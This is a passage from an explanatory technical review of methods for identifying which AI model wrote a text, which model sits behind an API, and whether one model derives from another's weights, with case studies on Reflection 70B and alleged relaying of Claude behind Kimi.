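The experiment added a learned update to the original weights of Llama and Qwen models and raised the update's strength in steps from 0 to 1. Using wording alone, a classifier distinguished the adapted versions from the original with an average accuracy of 60.2% for Llama and 70.5% for Qwen. Between neighbouring strengths, accuracy was only 51.5% and 56.5%, respectively. Only the weights changed, so the experiment shows that changing the weights is enough to change the style. This is harder to show with commercial services, whose other software may also affect the text.

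### Different prompts and languages

A classifier might learn how models answer particular kinds of prompt and fail on other kinds. Modarres and colleagues tested this by training on three collections of prompts and testing on a fourth. Average accuracy fell from 81.4% to 75.5%, a smaller drop than full paraphrasing caused.

Accuracy depended more on the task. In one of the held-out collections, it was 95.3% for arguments and advice, 87.8% for creative writing and 84.7% for explanations. It fell to 39.4% when models combined supplied notes and 35.9% when they rewrote a supplied passage, since both tasks leave a model less freedom to choose its words. It is therefore much harder for a teacher to confirm a suspicion that a chatbot polished a student's draft than a suspicion that it wrote the whole essay.

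The averages also hide large differences between models. The classifier recognised 75% of Claude Haiku 4.5's rewrites but 12.5% of GPT-4.1's, which is no better than guessing. An examiner therefore needs error rates for the model and task in dispute.

Comparing different models' replies to the same prompt makes it easier to tell which model wrote each one. Modarres and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all eight models' replies to a prompt and subtracted the average from each one, which removes much of the prompt's influence. Accuracy rose to 48.8% on rewriting and 53.1% on combining notes. The method can't be used on most texts found outside experiments, because the examiner must know the prompt and have every candidate model answer it.

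Models have recognisable styles in other languages too. When Modarres and colleagues trained and tested within one language, accuracy was 86.4% in Persian and 83.6% in Chinese, but it fell to between 19.7% and 39.0% when they tested in a different language from the one used in training. Sun and colleagues' classifier did well on Chinese translations, but it had trained on translated samples. An examiner with a Persian text should therefore collect Persian samples.

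### When the source may not be on the list

All the accuracies so far are for closed-set attribution, so they overstate how well the same classifier would do on a text of unknown origin.

Suppose a classifier chooses among five candidate models, including ChatGPT, and is right 97% of the time when one of them wrote the text. It receives 1,000 texts, 160 from each candidate and 200 from Grok, which is not a candidate. At the rate Sun and colleagues found for Grok, the classifier would label about 166 of Grok's texts as ChatGPT's. It would correctly label about 155 of ChatGPT's own texts, so more of the texts labelled "ChatGPT" would come from Grok than from ChatGPT.

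In *Who Wrote the Book?*, Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well existing methods handle open-set attribution of very long texts. Their collection, GhostWriteBench, contains 325 books by ten models, and the books average 49,000 words. For each book, the model wrote an outline and then the text in instalments, working from the outline, the previous instalment and a running summary. The researchers cut the first and last 1,500 tokens of every book to remove titles and other giveaways.

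They also proposed a method of their own, TRACE, which measures how predictable passages alternate with surprising ones. One version works as follows:

1. Run the book through GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and record its token probabilities at each point.
2. Calculate the entropy of those probabilities, e = −Σ p log p, adding up over all possible tokens. Entropy is 0 if GPT-2 gives one token a probability of 100%. With natural logarithms it is 0.69 if two tokens have 50% each, and it grows as the possibilities multiply.
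3. Pair each entropy value with the next one, plot all the pairs on a square, and smooth the result into a map of 50 by 50 points.
4. Find the most similar map among those of books by known models, and name that book's model if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

Another version uses each token's rank by probability under GPT-2 instead of the entropy. Neither version requires access to the weights of the model that wrote the book.

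The scores below are F1 scores for models with at least ten training books each. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a method misses a model's books or wrongly attributes other books to it. For a book by a model absent from training, the only correct answer is to reject every candidate.

| Method | Known models, familiar genres | Known models, new genres | Models absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
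| N-gram (counts short sequences in the text) | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| BERT-AA (a fine-tuned neural network) | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| DeTeCtive (a neural network that groups texts by author) | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| TRACE, entropy, comparing the maps' densities | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| TRACE, entropy, comparing the maps' slopes | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.37 |

Methods that are nearly perfect on known models mostly fail to recognise an unknown one, even when given a whole book. TRACE has the best score in the last column, but its lead over DeTeCtive is small compared with the variation between repeated runs. Results also depended on which model was missing. Across all the models, the better TRACE version scored 0.99 with DeepSeek's model missing, 0.32 with Kimi K2 missing and 0.17 with Qwen3-Max missing.

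Part of the problem is deciding how much confidence to require. In a balanced mixture of known and unknown sources, the n-gram method gave a text from a known source higher confidence than one from an unknown source about 90% of the time. Its score of 0.28 therefore suggests that the threshold was in the wrong place. Shetty and colleagues chose the thresholds using extra books by known models. Real examiners face the same difficulty, since they can't collect samples from a model they don't know about.

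In a test with books by ten human writers, TRACE got a perfect score for rejecting human authors, while DeTeCtive scored 0.16. The books came from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly older works, so a recent novel might be harder to tell from a model's writing.

A follow-up, *MultiGhostBench* (Greco, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), tested 928 books by five models in six languages. No method was consistently the best, so it is difficult to recommend one. Scores usually fell more with unfamiliar models than with new genres. With plenty of training data, the n-gram method handled unfamiliar models best in five of the six languages, although it had done worst in the English table above. More training data made XLM-RoBERTa, a neural classifier, worse at this in Italian, Chinese and English. Greco and colleagues suggest that it became overconfident.

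When the language changed, TRACE's score fell to nearly zero. XLM-RoBERTa did much better. After training on Italian books, it scored 0.98 on Spanish ones, though its average on Chinese books after training in other languages was only 0.58.

### New versions, short passages and edited text

A model can also be unfamiliar because its developer has updated it. Ko and colleagues trained classifiers on texts of 90 to 220 words from one version each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama, and tested them on three later versions. The classifiers only had to name the family, so random guessing would score 20%.

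The accuracy of Sun and colleagues' method fell from 99.6% on the original versions to 72.0% on the later ones, while that of Ko and colleagues' own method, ATLAS, fell from 99.7% to 84.3%. ATLAS adapts a copy of one language model to each family's writing and compares how probable the text is under each copy, much as Mosteller and Wallace compared Hamilton with Madison. It also caps the influence of any single token, which added about 4.6 percentage points on later versions in one comparison. ATLAS still got roughly one answer in six wrong on the later versions, which included close successors such as GPT-5.2 after GPT-5. These errors are another reason for an examiner to keep dated samples.

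A system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before the user's request, can also alter style. Ko and colleagues' system prompt for their training texts forbade headings, lists and markdown, so the classifiers reached their 99% accuracy without layout cues. For another test, they switched to patents and posts from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, and used a system prompt that told the models to write as a particular kind of person. Sun and colleagues' method still reached 95.0% accuracy, and ATLAS reached 98.0%. The topic and the system prompt changed together, so the test can't show how much each one mattered. When the model versions changed as well, accuracy dropped to 65.3% for Sun and colleagues' method and 74.3% for ATLAS.

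The amount of text an examiner needs depends on the method and on how the text has been altered. Sun and colleagues' classifier gained little beyond 256 tokens, or roughly 200 English words. The entropy version of TRACE needs about 10,000 tokens, and the rank version 50,000. When Modarres and colleagues tested which of eight models had written their most heavily altered texts, accuracy was about 22% with a 50-word extract from the beginning or middle of a reply, about 27% with one from the end, and about 50% with the whole reply, which had at least 400 words before alteration.

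Human editing is probably the most common complication, and none of these experiments measured its effect. In the closest test, GPT-4o mini paraphrased a third of the sentences, and Modarres and colleagues' accuracy fell from 81.4% to 77.9%. This suggests that light editing lowers accuracy only slightly. But GPT-4o mini rewrites every text in much the same way, whereas people differ in what they cut and add, and some edit to disguise the source. Ko and colleagues leave jointly written text to future work, which would require determining who contributed each part instead of choosing one author for the whole.

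## Can an auditor tell which model answers behind an API?

Customers can't see what runs behind an API, so a provider that advertises an expensive model could save money by answering with a cheaper one. An auditor can usually detect this if the provider does it for every request and the auditor has trustworthy samples from the advertised model. Detection is much harder if the provider switches models for only a few requests or certain customers, or uses a slightly compressed version of the advertised model.

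Unlike someone who has only a finished text, an auditor can choose prompts that bring out differences between models and send the same prompt many times. A few hundred replies show far more than a single reply about how often a model gives a particular answer.

### Identifying a model with eight queries

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presents a tool that tries to identify the model inside an application whose system prompt and sampling settings are unknown. The idea comes from network security, where specialists identify a computer's operating system by sending it unusual messages and studying its responses.

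A good query for identifying a model gets different replies from different models but similar replies from the same model under different settings. For instance, models asked how large their training data was tend to invent answers that differ from model to model. Refusals are useful because their wording varies between models and a system prompt rarely changes it. Even asking a model who created it helps, although many models name the wrong company.

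Pasquini and colleagues began with about 50 queries, some their own and some written by ChatGPT. They used a greedy search, which makes the best available choice at each step, to find eight that worked well together. Queries that reveal little by themselves can still add to a set if they separate models that the others confuse. LLMmap then turns the replies into a fingerprint:

1. An existing embedding model converts each query and each reply into a list of 1,024 numbers.
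2. LLMmap joins the two lists and compresses them to 384 numbers.
3. A small neural network combines the eight results into a single list of 384 numbers, which is the fingerprint.

The researchers trained this network on simulated applications with 60 different system prompts and a range of temperatures. The closed-set version distinguished 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy. The open-set version finds the nearest fingerprint in a database, so an auditor can add a new model without retraining the network.

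LLMmap was less successful at identifying which model a derived model came from, a task it wasn't designed for. In *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), the open-set version ranked the right parent first in 5 of 22 cases.

### Comparing two sets of replies

A customer usually wants to know only whether the service is running the model it advertises, not which of 42 models is answering. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treat this as a comparison of two samples in *Model Equality Testing*. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted reference, then tests whether both sets of replies could have come from the same probability distribution. For an open-weight model, the reference can be the published weights run on the auditor's own computer. To check whether a service has changed, the auditor can use its earlier replies as the reference.

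The test needs a measure of how similar two replies are, which statisticians call a kernel. The kernel that worked best for Gao and colleagues counts the positions at which two replies have the same token:

k(y, y′) = number of positions i where yᵢ = y′ᵢ

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses the kernel to compare similarity within each set with similarity between the sets:

MMD = average k within the reference set + average k within the API set − 2 × average k between the sets

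If both sets come from the same distribution, replies should match across the sets about as often as within them, and the MMD should be close to zero.

Suppose an auditor asks each source four times to continue "The morning was", and counts each word as a token.

| Reference | API |
|---|---|
| warm and sunny | cold but sunny |
| warm and dry | cold but dry |
| warm and sunny | cold but dry |
| mild and sunny | mild but dry |

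There are six ways to pair the reference replies. Together those pairs have 12 matching words, an average of 2, and the same is true of the API replies. The 16 pairs that take one reply from each column have only 7 matches, an average of 0.4375. So:

MMD = 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.4375 = 3.125

To check whether chance could explain this, the auditor uses a permutation test, which divides the eight replies into two groups of four in each of the 35 possible ways and recalculates the MMD each time. If the API and the reference behave identically, the original grouping is no more likely than any other to have the highest MMD. Here it does have the highest, and the next highest is 1.96. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the distributions are the same, is therefore 1/35, or about 0.029. That is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the auditor concludes that the API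 doesn't behave like the reference. Real samples have too many possible groupings to try them all, so software tries a random selection. It also compares only replies to the same prompt.

This kernel misses some differences between models because it treats each position separately. If one model answers "warm and sunny" half the time and "cold and dry" the other half, and another splits its answers evenly between "warm and dry" and "cold and sunny", they never give the same answer. But both models use each word equally often at each position, so the true MMD between them is zero. Some kernels can detect such differences, but those that Gao and colleagues tried needed more samples to detect the differences that matter in practice.

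### How well the test works

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. Gao and colleagues measured it by asking models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages, with ten replies per snippet and a false positive rate of 5%. Median power was 77.4% against altered versions of the same model, some watermarked and others quantized, meaning that their weights were stored less precisely to save memory and computation. Power was much lower against the mildest compression, which stores each weight in 16 bits instead of 32.

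It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from an encyclopedia.

Replacing the model altogether was easier to detect. Different models divide text into different tokens, so Gao and colleagues compared characters instead for these swaps. The test detected every swap except some within the Llama family. For the 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1, it detected the difference 75% of the time.

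"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports a summer 2024 audit of 31 endpoints through which nine companies offered four Llama models. An endpoint failed only if its replies differed from those of both the full-precision and the 16-bit weights. Eleven failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon Bedrock's four. Each endpoint cost less than a dollar to audit.

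Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, with an MMD of 0.03 in both cases. Its replies were less varied than the reference model's, which a change in sampling settings could also cause, so the distance doesn't show that Perplexity was using another company's model. Gao's co-author Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the audited companies, and all of its endpoints passed. Gao and colleagues disclosed the connection and said they had shared nothing with any provider before publication.

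### Innocent reasons for failing

A failed equality test shows that replies have changed, but not why. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* blamed infrastructure bugs for a decline in the quality of Claude's answers. An equality test might have flagged those answers even though Claude was still writing them.

Honest providers also make choices that affect the output. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists temperature, rules that exclude improbable tokens, repetition penalties, default system prompts and the software that runs the model. Providers seldom document these choices. An auditor who compares a service with only one configuration of the advertised model can mistake the effect of any of these choices for substitution of another model.

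*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured how often one audit made this mistake. The table shows how often the audit raised a flag after each change.

| What the provider changed | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Temperature, slightly | 8% |
| Temperature, raised a lot | 30% |
| Temperature, set to zero | 60% |
| How much the model reasons before replying | 61% |
| The model itself | 78% |

A model swap is about ten times as likely to be flagged as a slight change in temperature (78 ÷ 8), but only 1.3 times as likely as a change in the amount of reasoning (78 ÷ 61), so a flag does little to distinguish a swap from a change in reasoning. An auditor could reduce the problem by collecting reference samples at several reasoning settings, as Gao and colleagues did at two levels of precision.

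Using two different methods also helps. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied LLMmap and equality testing to "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models. At one reseller, equality testing showed that replies sold as GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 differed from the official models' replies to both mathematics and science questions, and LLMmap found discrepancies too. Because the two methods agreed, a sampling fluke is unlikely, though a hidden system prompt could still affect both tests. According to the study, passing an equality test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the replies the auditor collected.

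### Providers that swap only some replies

A dishonest provider can make an audit much harder. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that randomly mix replies from the real model with replies from a substitute, or that recognise benchmark questions and use the real model only for those.

The definition of MMD shows why mixing works so well. If a provider sends a random share ρ of requests to a substitute, then:

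MMD for the mixture = ρ² × MMD for a complete swap

If the provider sends one request in ten to the substitute, the MMD is a hundredth of its value for a complete swap. The random error in the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of replies, so the auditor needs about 100 times as many replies. An audit that took 250 replies from each source would need about 25,000 from each, and a one-dollar audit would cost about a hundred dollars.

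*API-TAIL* calls substituting another model for a small share of replies "the hard and economically relevant regime", since the provider saves money while most replies still come from the advertised model. Its method runs the advertised model locally and calculates how likely that model was to write each reply. An auditor can then look for the few replies that the model would almost never produce, which an average over all replies would hide. But this requires the weights, so outsiders can't use it to audit a service that claims to offer a closed model.

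If the provider chooses whom to deceive, an auditor whose account always gets the real model will find nothing wrong, however many requests it sends. The best protection is to make the audit look like ordinary use. LLMmap's eight published queries are easy to recognise, but an equality test can use a customer's everyday prompts and run from a customer's account. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) is pessimistic about any audit based only on behaviour or style, and instead examines the reasoning summaries that some services display.

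### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024, Matt Shumer, who ran the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, which he described as a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B and the best open-source model in the world. Other people struggled to reproduce his results, according to VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024). The testing company Artificial Analysis had used the model through a private API but couldn't confirm which model was answering, according to The Decoder's *World's best open source model falls short of promised performance*. The weights that the developers uploaded later performed significantly worse than the API.

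Users began to suspect that the API was passing their requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *Report*, gileneo's thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, commenters pointed to a system message users had extracted, an unexpected tag, how the API split text into tokens, and signs that something was removing the word "Claude" from replies.

Tokenization was potentially the best of these clues. Claude and Llama split text into tokens differently, and fine-tuning normally leaves this unchanged. If an API cuts off replies after a fixed number of tokens, the point where a known text breaks off can help show which tokenizer the API uses. In another thread, *Reflection-Llama-3.1-70B was sonnet 3.5* (Enigrand, 2024), a user posted results from running the published weights at home. Somebody replied that the accusation was about the API, so tests of the weights couldn't answer it.

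Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied training data and run the API, published a post-mortem about a month after the launch. He accepted that some of the strange behaviour could be reproduced but denied using Claude or filtering words. He blamed a bug for some of the inflated scores. The score on one mathematics benchmark fell from 79.7% to 70.8%. He also released the weights, data and code. VentureBeat quotes several people who were still unconvinced, and a Reddit user pointed out that a month was long enough to train a new model to reproduce the suspicious replies.

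An equality test in the API's first days, comparing its replies with those of the uploaded weights, would have shown whether the two behaved alike and could have avoided much of this argument. Testing for Claude would have been harder. A hidden system prompt and a word filter would change Claude's replies, so the API could fail an equality test against Claude even if Claude had written every reply. The auditor would have needed to give Claude the extracted system message and check whether the API was much closer to Claude than to any Llama model. Nobody could run either test properly after the original API was gone, unless they had saved enough replies.

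### Claude behind Kimi

In September 2026, a much larger company, Moonshot AI, faced a similar accusation. Anthropic said in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. It said Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic also accused Moonshot of saving at least some of the exchanges to train its own models.

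Anthropic's published evidence on this point consists of traffic figures and descriptions of what some customers were doing, such as an engineer building an internal system for a large state-owned company. Anthropic published no replies for outsiders to compare and no estimate of what share of Kimi's traffic went to Claude. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, according to the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*. Later that month, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported, citing unnamed people, that China's internet regulator was investigating. The investigation suggests the regulator took the allegation seriously, but doesn't confirm it.

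An outsider could have tested the allegation while the relaying was going on by comparing the Kimi service's outputs with those of the Kimi model in question, provided that Moonshot had published the model's weights. A resemblance to Claude would be ambiguous, since Kimi could have picked it up in training. The published weights include the effects of that training, so they provide a fair baseline.

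Even so, an equality test could easily have missed the relaying. If Moonshot had sent a random 2% of requests to Claude, the MMD would have been 1/2,500 of its value for a complete swap. Moonshot may also have chosen which requests to relay. In a related allegation, Anthropic said DeepSeek relayed requests from selected users who had reached DeepSeek's models through coding tools such as Claude Code. An auditor testing DeepSeek's ordinary chat page would have seen nothing unusual.

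Anthropic could check more directly by searching its own logs for replies that customers had saved from Kimi. Two models would almost never produce the same long reply word for word by chance, so even a few exact matches would be strong evidence. Anthropic's account of the Moonshot case doesn't include any such matches.

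## Can outputs show that one model was built from another's weights?

Outputs can give strong evidence that two models share weights, because fine-tuning, merging and compression leave much of a model's behaviour intact. The main difficulty is that separately trained models can also behave alike, sometimes more than a parent and its descendant do. The test that best tells these cases apart requires a record of the order in which the developer fed training data to the original model.

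### Why a derived model still behaves like its parent

Fine-tuning uses far less data than pre-training, so a model fine-tuned on legal documents will probably continue a sentence about surgery much as it did before. Merging combines the weights of several models, so the merged model keeps some of the behaviour of each. Compression shifts token probabilities slightly.

In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 32 open-weight models 250 unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of Bhutan is", and listed the 20 tokens that each model ranked highest at a layer close to its output. To compare two lists, they divided the number of shared tokens by the number of distinct tokens across both lists. Two lists of 20 that share 10 tokens score 10 ÷ 30 = 0.33.

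Qwen2.5-32B and its post-trained version had a similarity score of 0.81, while models with no documented relationship averaged 0.22. A DeepSeek model scored 0.92 against the original when compressed to 8 bits per weight and 0.85 when compressed to 4 bits. Compressing the post-trained Qwen model to 4 bits gave a score of 0.82, so compression changed the lists about as much as post-training had.

Unrelated models produce some of the same outputs because they have learned the same language and many of the same facts. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compared small pre-trained models on sentences with no obvious next word. Pairs still chose the same next token 33% of the time on average, and two sizes of GPT-2 did so 64% of the time. An examiner who finds 50% agreement therefore can't interpret it without knowing how often unrelated models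 agree with the suspect model.

### Testing agreement against a control group

Nikolić and colleagues' test checks whether the suspect model B agrees with A more often than with any of a group of control models. The controls should do similar work to A but must not be ancestors of B. The test needs only written replies:

1. Have chatbots write thousands of unfinished sentences of 5 to 20 words, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile".
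2. Send them to A, B and the controls, and record the most probable first token of each reply.
3. Calculate μ, the share of prompts on which A and B give the same token, and μᵢ, the share on which control i and B do.
4. For each control, calculate a p-value for the null hypothesis, which is the claim that the test tries to reject. Here it is that μ is no greater than μᵢ.
5. Conclude that B derives from A only if the test rejects the null hypothesis for every control.

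The p-value comes from a z-test, which divides the difference between the two shares by its expected random error. With T prompts, and p as the average of the two shares:

z = (μ − μᵢ) ÷ √(2p(1 − p) ÷ T)

Each extra comparison adds another chance of a false positive, so the Holm–Bonferroni correction makes the thresholds stricter. With three controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05 ÷ 3, the next at most 0.05 ÷ 2, and the largest at most 0.05. In this invented example, B agrees with A on 48% of prompts.

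| Control | Agreement with B | p-value with 1,000 prompts | p-value with 3,000 prompts | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 0.0002 | under 0.0001 | 0.017 |
| Second | 43% | 0.012 | under 0.0001 | 0.025 |
| Third | 45% | 0.089 | 0.010 | 0.05 |

With 1,000 prompts, the test doesn't link B to A because A's lead over the third control could be due to chance, but with 3,000 prompts and the same percentages, it does. More prompts make the test sensitive to smaller differences, including ones that have nothing to do with whether B was built from A's weights.

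The same thing happened with real models. Nikolić and colleagues measured precision, the share of the test's conclusions that were right, and recall, the share of derived models for which it found the parent. In a collection of models under a billion weights, with 383 parent–child pairs, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90 to 95% and recall 80 to 90% across this collection and another of larger models. Recall can't rise much further, because the true parent was the most similar model in only 89% of cases in one collection and 93% in the other.

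Those figures come from the harder task of finding a parent among all the candidates. When the examiner named one suspected parent, precision was close to 100%. But Nikolić and colleagues chose the wrong parents at random. Real owners tend to accuse models that already resemble theirs, so mistakes are likely to be more common in practice.

Precision depends heavily on which models serve as controls. With only four controls picked at random, it fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the more varied set of small ones. General chatbots are poor controls for a coding model, just as writers of other genres are poor impostors when testing who wrote a detective story.

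An examiner can use fewer queries by choosing prompts on which the known models disagree. This cut the number needed from 3,000 to about 500 without reducing accuracy.

### Shared data can look like shared weights

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which the agreement test fails. Two versions of Pythia 1.4B, an open model built for research, were trained separately, the first on a large text collection and the second on the same collection with duplicates removed. They chose the same next token on 79.8% of prompts, while a fine-tuned version of the first agreed with it on only 77.1%.

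The ten larger models that Nikolić and colleagues used as controls agreed with Pythia 1.4B on 49 to 65% of prompts. The test would therefore have wrongly classified the two Pythia models as parent and child, with a p-value of about 0.00001. Kuditipudi and colleagues took their prompts from Pythia's training data, which may have raised the agreement. The two models were unusually similar, but the similarity came from their data. A control trained on the same data would have prevented the mistake, but developers seldom disclose enough for an examiner to find one.

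Wu and colleagues found the same pattern when they grouped pairs of models by their documented relationship.

| Relationship | Pairs | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 |
| One fine-tuned from the other | 3 | 0.39 |
| Same family, different size | 36 | 0.38 |
| Same developer, successive generations | 30 | 0.37 |
| None documented | 418 | 0.22 |

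The top two rows are based on three pairs each. The fine-tuned models are an extreme case, since DeepSeek had retrained them on the outputs of its R1 model. Shared vocabulary also inflates the scores, so Wu and colleagues subtracted the overlap between two models' lists for different prompts. This left the top two rows almost level, at 0.35 and 0.33. With or without this correction, a high score can't distinguish shared data from shared weights.

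TokenPrint is more useful for narrowing down a list of possible parents. For five of DeepSeek's R1 distillations, the model that supplied the weights was always among the two most similar of 33 candidates, but it ranked first only once. In one case, the top-ranked candidate was another R1 distillation with the same teacher but a different parent. Wu and colleagues say the method shouldn't serve as standalone proof.

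They also tested how much access the method needs, using the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair (0.5 is chance). The AUC for distinguishing pairs within a family from pairs across families was 0.90 with the top 20 output tokens and 0.87 with only the top five. An API that returns a few token probabilities is therefore enough.

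### The order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the problem of shared data by testing for traces of the order in which A was trained on its data. Models assign slightly higher probabilities to passages from late in their training than to earlier ones. Developers usually shuffle the data before training, so the order is random, and a separately trained model should not reflect it even if it learned from the same passages. The name "palimpsestic" comes from palimpsests, reused parchments on which earlier writing remains faintly visible.

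The null hypothesis is that B is statistically independent of A's training run. When the examiner can query B, the test works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of passages from A's training data and note when each one occurred.
2. Calculate the probability that B assigns to each passage, and divide it by the probability from an unrelated model, since some passages are easier to predict than others.
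3. Calculate the Spearman correlation ρ, which compares the passages' ranking by this ratio with their ranking by training date.
4. Calculate how often a random order would produce a correlation at least as high.

Shuffling is what makes the p-value exact. Five passages can occur in 120 orders, all equally likely. If B's ratios put them in exactly the order of A's training, the p-value is 1/120, or about 0.008. For n passages, a standard formula replaces the counting:

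t = ρ × √((n − 2) ÷ (1 − ρ²))

The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1. A correlation of 0.02 across 1,000 passages gives t = 0.63 and a p-value of about 0.26, which is not statistically significant. The same correlation across 100,000 passages gives t = 6.3 and a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰.

The palimpsestic test correctly matched each of the two Pythia models that would have defeated the agreement test to its own training order. The first model's p-value was about 10⁻²³ against its own order and 0.15 against the other model's. The second model's p-values were about 5 × 10⁻²³ and 0.96. The test also revealed an apparent labelling error. A published Pythia model described as trained on the collection without duplicates showed no trace of that collection's training order, but matched the full collection's order with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

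Kuditipudi and colleagues then tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, another open research family. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six. The three clearest failures were small models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The trace was still detectable in an OLMo model that had trained on another 544 billion tokens, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰, although the examiner had to score 64 million tokens to find it.

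B's token probabilities help but aren't essential. Kuditipudi and colleagues gave an OLMo model the first 16 tokens of three million passages and recorded whether its next token matched the original. One attempt per passage gave a p-value of 0.00016. They estimated that a test on 64 million tokens would cost about $179 at GPT-4.1 mini's May 2025 price.

A tiny p-value shows that B depends on A's training run, but B can depend on it without copying A's weights. Pythia models of different sizes saw the same data in the same order, and four separately trained ones all matched that order, with p-values from about 10⁻²³ to 10⁻¹⁸⁴. A student trained on A's outputs isn't strictly independent of A's training run either, though Kuditipudi and colleagues didn't test whether it picks up enough of the order to be detectable.

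The test also relies on an honest record of the training order. An owner who invented the order after querying B could arrange it to produce a correlation, so an outside examiner would want proof that the record predates the dispute. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers who don't want to reveal all their training data could disclose the order of a harmless part, such as Wikipedia articles.

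### When the examiner has only text

A model's owner may have only text to test, such as posts from a social media account that seems to run on the model. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two versions of the palimpsestic test for this situation.

The version that needs less computation searches A's training data for sequences of up to eight tokens that also occur in the text, and checks whether matches are more common in the data used later in training. It needs a lot of text. For an unaltered Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens, 0.025 with 1.28 million and 0.0003 with 19.2 million. After the model had trained for another 10% of its original run, the median was 0.044 even with 19.2 million tokens. This version might help to estimate how much of a platform's content comes from A, but it can't show whether a single account with a few hundred posts is using A.

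The other version needs far less text but much more computing. The owner returns to a late checkpoint of A and repeats the end of its training several times, shuffling the remaining data differently each time. If A wrote the text, the text should be more probable under the real A than under these copies:

z = (score under A − average score under the copies) ÷ standard deviation of the copies' scores

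In experiments with models of only three million weights, 320 tokens were enough for p-values below 0.001. Kuditipudi and colleagues ran a more realistic test on three versions of OLMo 2 7B whose developers had shuffled about the last 1% of the data differently. With 640 tokens, roughly 500 words, the median p-value was 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or more. These p-values are approximate because they assume normally distributed scores, and they varied widely because there were only two copies for comparison.

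Fine-tuning weakens this version quickly. In the small-scale experiments, it stopped working once B's fine-tuning data amounted to 1% of A's training data, even with 32,000 tokens of text. A positive result also doesn't show that anyone else has a copy of A, since the author may have used A through its official service.

### Prompts that bring out inherited quirks

Most owners can't use the palimpsestic test because they won't disclose their training data or didn't record its order. Some newer methods instead look for prompts on which A behaves in a way that other models probably don't.

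*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, by Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), presents LLMPrint, which tests about 300 arbitrary preferences between two words of the same kind, such as "rose" and "lily". Each prompt asks the model to output a random word and ends with 20 tokens that look like gibberish. An automated search, which needs A's weights, adjusts these tokens to minimise:

−log σ(z⁺ − z⁻) + 0.5 × |z⁺ − z⁻| + max(0, R − z⁺)

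z⁺ and z⁻ are A's raw scores for the two words, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and R combines the scores of all other tokens. The sum of the first two terms is smallest when the two words are equally likely, and the third term discourages A from choosing any other token. As a result, A gives the two words nearly equal probability. Which word is slightly more likely depends on small details of A's weights, which a separately trained model is unlikely to reproduce.

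The examiner sends each prompt to the suspect 100 times and counts which word it produces more often. The suspect counts as derived if its preferences match A's at a rate more than 1.64 standard deviations above the average for 13 unrelated models. Hu and colleagues tested five original models and almost 700 derived ones. Using only written replies, LLMPrint detected between 81% and 98% of the derived models, depending on the original and whether it had been further trained or compressed. The false positive rate was at most 1.5%. LLMPrint also detected 64 of 70 merged models that contained Llama 3 8B.

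Many of the models that the method missed after further training had deteriorated, and those derived from Mistral 7B had lost about 20 percentage points on standard benchmarks. Preparing the prompts for an 8-billion-weight model takes about 60 hours on one graphics processor, but the owner only has to do it once.

Stemma, designed by Zhang and colleagues, compares models by their mistakes. Its name comes from manuscript studies, where scholars infer that two copies are related from the variants they share. The examiner gives A 3,000 multiple-choice exam questions and keeps those on which A consistently makes the same mistake. Each question appears four times with its options in different positions, to rule out a habit of choosing, say, option B. Stemma discards questions on which an unrelated model tends to make the same mistake, and selects the 40 best of the rest.

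Selecting the questions makes a derived model much easier to tell from an unrelated one. On 40 random questions, a post-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as the original 32 times, and an unrelated Qwen model did so 21 times. On the 40 selected questions, the figures were 39 and 10.

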